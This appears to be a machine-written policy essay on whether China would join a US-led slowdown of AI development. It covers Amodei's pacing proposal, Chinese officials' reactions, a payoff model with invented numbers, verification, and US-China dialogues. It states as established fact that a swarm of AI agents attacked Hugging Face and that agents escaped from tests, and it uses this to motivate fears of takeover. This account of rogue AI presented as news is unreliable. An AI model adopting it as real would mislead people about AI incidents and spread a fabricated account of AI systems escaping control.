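In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they lead China. Beijing has no lead, so it has even less reason to slow down first. It would probably join a slowdown only if its leaders thought losing control of AI was fairly likely and expected a deal to leave China a chance of catching up. By early December the US and Chinese governments had agreed to talk about AI, but neither had publicly offered to slow its development.

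### What did Amodei propose?

Amodei distinguished pacing from a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He changed his mind about speed because AI had begun to help build its own successors, and because he feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over much of the internet. He thought an extra year or two of safety work would greatly reduce the danger.

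His plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would work inside each company with the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, to the extent that they could verify it.

Competition from China limits the second step. In a passage that Qian quotes, Amodei warned that if American companies slowed down by more than their lead, Chinese projects "will pull ahead", so he wanted to make that lead as large as possible. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists the means he supported: restrictions on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against the theft of models, and measures against distillation.

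In a second essay, published on 30 November, Amodei asked Congress for a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. A new model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before it could help build its successor. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed the training of its next model by at least six weeks. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that he wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If every American company delayed by six weeks and China did not slow at all, the American companies would lose 12% to 23% of that lead.

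He still opposed a complete halt. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It’s* (2026) quotes him calling a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build AI first.

### How did China respond?

The first Chinese replies questioned Amodei's motives. China Daily called support for pacing from Amodei, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, CNA reports. The Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook" for holding back Chinese AI. On 14 September Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt AI governance.

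The newspapers had some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei proposed both slowing AI and tightening chip controls on China. Anthropic had also argued, in an essay about AI leadership in 2028, that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official who read both could reasonably conclude that the company wanted China to stay behind. But someone who feared both dangerous AI and Chinese power would make the same proposals, so they don't show that Amodei's safety concerns were insincere.

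China Daily also complained that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". The objection is to being left out, and China could drop it if Washington offered to negotiate with it as an equal. The Global Times warned that excluding China would increase the risk of losing control of AI. Neither newspaper said what China would accept in return for being included.

Two senior advisers discussed a slowdown in December at a forum at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. One was Gao Wen, who directs Peng Cheng Laboratory and sits on a national advisory committee on AI strategy. "Development is paramount," he said, according to the Free Press Journal, an Indian newspaper that drew on the South China Morning Post's account. He argued that regulators shouldn't curb progress because of any single worry and should focus on making systems trustworthy.

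Gong Ke of Nankai University said that evidence and market forces should set the pace of AI, not powerful people with vested interests. He compared AI to civil aviation, where strict safety rules haven't prevented innovation. The comparison supports regulation more than leaving the pace to the market, because an airline can't fly a new type of aircraft until a regulator has certified it. Gong did want to require companies to report accidents.

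Gao would still restrict systems that could go beyond their original design limits or rewrite their own goals. China could apply this restriction without the United States. It might cover part of what DeepSeek and Z.ai hope to build, since a model that designs its successor could give it different goals. Much of the discussion in Hong Kong was about such self-improving systems, and the panellists reportedly agreed that the industry was already dealing with them.

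It is hard to know when the exception applies. Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chaired the session, warned that developers may not know in advance when a model will cross the limits set for it. If so, regulators would either act too late by waiting for proof or restrict some harmless research by acting early. Gao and Gong advise the government but don't speak for it, so their remarks are better evidence of what is acceptable to say in public than of what Xi would decide.

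### What does each side gain or lose?

Each country can slow down or continue, which gives four outcomes:

| | The United States slows | The United States continues |
|---|---|---|
| **China slows** | Both have more time for safety work. China may stay second. | China falls further behind and could still suffer from an American accident. |
| **China continues** | China catches up somewhat, but has fewer new American models to learn from. A Chinese accident becomes more likely to be the first. | The race goes on. The risk is highest, and China stays months behind but may catch up. |

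Beijing's choice depends on how likely it thinks loss of control over AGI is and whether it expects a joint slowdown to keep China in second place. A simple calculation shows how these beliefs interact. Its values are invented, so the pattern matters more than the exact results.

Let *r* be the chance of a disastrous loss of control if both countries continue. For Beijing, a disaster is worth 0 and a race without a disaster is worth 100. The other three outcomes are as follows:

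- If both slow, the risk is *r*/2. Without a disaster, this outcome is worth 100 if China can still catch up and 90 if it can't.
- If only the United States slows, the risk is three-quarters of *r*, and China's better position is worth 110.
- If only China slows, the risk is nine-tenths of *r*, because the most capable models are American, and China's worse position is worth 80.

Beijing would then rather accept a joint slowdown that kept China in second place than race if 90(1 − *r*/2) were greater than 100(1 − *r*), which is true when *r* is above 18%. The table gives the results of the same calculation for each choice.

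| Beijing would rather... | If a deal lets China catch up | If a deal keeps China second |
|---|---|---|
| join a slowdown than race | at any risk above zero | above 18% |
| keep to the deal than secretly continue | above 31% | above 53% |
| slow down alone than race | above 71% | above 71% |

If Beijing put the chance of disaster from AGI at 20%, the top of Geoffrey Hinton's estimate, it would join a slowdown even if that kept China behind the United States, but it would do better still by secretly continuing development. It would slow down alone only if it thought disaster was much more likely than not. josefely (2026) also argues in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work.

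The first threshold depends heavily on how much Beijing dislikes being second. If staying second were worth 70 to Beijing instead of 90, the risk would have to exceed 46% before it favored a joint slowdown.

Chinese leaders probably put the risk well below that. CNA finds that they generally think they can govern AI, and even the *Qiushi* article on an intelligence explosion didn't propose slowing down. In November 2025, Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* made the stronger claim that the Chinese don't really believe in superintelligence, because otherwise they would be more worried about American models being one or two years ahead.

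Chinese leaders who expected AI to remain an ordinary technology would see little reason to slow down, but they would also mind second place less, because China could make up for weaker models by using them more widely in factories and weapons. If they came to believe in superintelligence, they would fear losing control of AI more, but they would also have more to lose by letting the United States build it first.

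### Would a joint slowdown keep China in second place?

Beijing's interest in a joint slowdown would depend on the kind of limit. If both countries agreed to improve their models at the same slower rate, China would stay about as far behind as it is now. If they agreed on a ceiling for model capability, Chinese developers could catch up while American developers, having reached it first, waited. Amodei's waiting period is closer to an equal rate than to a ceiling. Washington would probably prefer an equal rate, and Beijing a ceiling.

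*How to Make an AI Deal With China* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that puts it permanently second. It proposes that Washington threaten to throttle China's AI development to get a mutual agreement. A credible threat would make racing worth less to Beijing, so a joint slowdown would become attractive at a lower level of risk. The threat could also fail, because it would seem to confirm the view that Americans talk about safety to hold China back, and because Washington already restricts chips so heavily that it may have few large threats left.

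Chinese suspicion of such deals predates Amodei's essay. Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China* recounts a meeting in Beijing where its American writer told someone that the United States and the Soviet Union had taken more than a decade after the Cuban Missile Crisis to build nuclear coordination. The person replied, "That did not end well for the Soviet Union." This is one anonymous remark, but it helps explain why American comparisons with arms control may not reassure Chinese officials. The Soviet Union had roughly as many nuclear weapons as the United States by the time the two countries limited them, whereas China would be negotiating while behind in AI.

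### What would verification change?

Verification would make cheating less tempting. If American inspectors could discover a secret Chinese training run before it was finished, Washington would resume its own work, and Beijing would find itself in a race again instead of gaining the advantage of continuing alone. In the example above, this lowers the minimum risk at which Beijing would keep to a deal from 53% to 18%. Verification would reduce Washington's temptation to cheat in the same way.

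Inspectors would have to work quickly, because a country that discovered a violation only at the end of a 100-day training run would lose roughly three months. That delay would shrink the American lead but put China further behind, so Beijing would need to be at least as sure about American laboratories as Washington was about Chinese ones. Beijing would also worry about models that American companies use internally for months before release, which could secretly speed up their research.

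Amodei's main tool is the embedded evaluator, who can see whether a company follows its stated practices. CNA reports that China has not proposed anything similar. Evaluators from an American organisation would have trouble getting access to DeepSeek, since Chinese officials worry about what the company's staff might reveal abroad. Each country could use its own evaluators, but each would then have to trust the other's reports.

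Technology might replace some of that trust. In July 2026 more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing AI development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, also calls for faster work on verification technology, so that governments that distrust each other could still make agreements. They are unsure whether the benefits of pacing outweigh its costs, but think governments need the tools ready in case it becomes necessary. Meters on chips or power lines would be less intrusive than foreign inspectors stationed in laboratories, but they would detect little of the research that needs few chips.

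Even if better verification made Beijing certain that the United States would obey a deal, Beijing could still refuse it if the terms kept China in second place.

### Will any lead feel large enough to Washington?

Qian doubts that the United States will ever feel far enough ahead to slow down. During her trip to Washington, several people told her that stricter export controls would widen the US lead and make slowing down more comfortable. When she asked how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that the implicit answer is "the larger, the better", so "get ahead first" can justify delaying regulation indefinitely.

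In her view, the obstacle is more psychological than technical. Chinese models have stayed months behind, but Americans keep finding other reasons to feel threatened, such as China's engineers, data, electricity, popular open models and rapid adoption of AI. She notes that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity can't replace the advanced chips that China lacks. She thinks Americans often mistake Chinese plans for achievements, or a few successful companies for the whole country.

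American officials' statements support her. Donald Trump told reporters in November that "whoever wins SI wins" (SI is short for super intelligence, his preferred name for AI). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the United States was ahead and "must stay ahead" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*). Neither said how large a lead would be enough. Trump had made the same argument in September when he opposed calls to slow down (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*).

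A good reply to Qian is that Washington may be able to slow down without giving up its lead. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader to escape the wind. They train on the outputs of American models, copy methods that others have tested, and buy training data after the price has fallen. If American models improved more slowly, Chinese developers would have less to draw on.

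ChinaTalk estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help. The larger figure comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, which calculated that leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as Chinese ones and that this should put them about 13 months ahead. The institute estimated, from little evidence, that distillation closes about half of that gap.

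If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, as these estimates suggest, and each doubling is worth the same, American companies that gave up half their compute would lose roughly three months of their lead. ChinaTalk expects limits on compute or automated research to remove much of the US lead, but not all of it. If companies instead kept improving their models but released them later, Chinese developers would wait longer for new ones to copy, and the true gap might widen. But later releases wouldn't slow the most advanced research, so they would do less to prevent a loss of control inside the laboratory.

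In *How to pace the US frontier*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) agree that American limits would also slow China, because China would have weaker American models to distil and less valuable algorithms to steal. They suggest that the United States could begin with its own rules and then seek an international agreement.

The reply has two weaknesses. First, Anthropic says early evidence suggests its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90% to 99%. If those defences hold, China will fall further behind at first but depend less on American progress, so a later American slowdown would give it more chance to catch up. Second, if Qian is right that the obstacle is psychological, a calculation about compute may not persuade the officials who feel threatened. Anthropic's six-week delay shows one company will slow down without waiting for a larger lead, but no government has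 done the same.

If Chinese leaders believe Washington will always want a larger lead, they will expect the United States to continue whatever China does, and they will see no point in slowing down alone. But if they believe slower progress at the American frontier would also slow China, they will have less to gain by continuing while the Americans hold back, which would make a joint slowdown somewhat easier to sustain.

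### What have the two governments agreed?

Before 2026, the main US-China agreement on AI covered only the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that a human, not AI, must control the decision to use one, as China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026) recounts. The agreement placed no limits on how either country developed AI.

The United States and China discussed AI again at economic talks in September 2026, shortly before Xi visited Washington. Xinhua described the exchanges as "candid, in-depth and constructive" (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

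After the summit, the White House announced a regular U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. It also announced a separate channel for communicating about incidents. Its fact sheet didn't define an incident, so the channel might cover any agent that escapes from a test, such as those that attacked Hugging Face, or only cases that threaten national security.

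The two governments described the dialogue differently. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" instead of artificial intelligence. China's statement of 26 September called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. According to Reuters, Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new term, which is weaker than agreeing to adopt it. The disagreement could matter if negotiators had to decide whether a rule covered all AI or only the most powerful systems.

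Washington also limited what the dialogue could lead to. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported Bessent's statement that the dialogue had begun. Sputnik is Russian state media, and its summary gave no meeting date or list of participants.

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the APEC summit of Pacific economies. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions by itself. Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), gave a broader and less specific account, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and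 keep AI under human control.

No written statement after the talks included the military agreement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, so outsiders know its terms only from Bessent. Trump claimed that he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. But VOA reports that he has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation".

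Neither Trump nor Xi announced a limit on AI training. Three days before they met, the US Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Bessent said that their agreement to involve humans in military AI decisions had nothing to do with the competition for AI supremacy.

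There is no public evidence that either government has used the incident channel. Whether the dialogue has started is less clear. Bessent said it had begun, and Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* notes that he had earlier met Vice Premier He Lifeng to set it up. But The Free Press Journal reports that the two men did not appear to hold a follow-up meeting on it in Shenzhen. In Hong Kong, Gong Ke suggested that the governments put the channel into practice by agreeing on what counts as an AI accident and which accidents they must report to each other.
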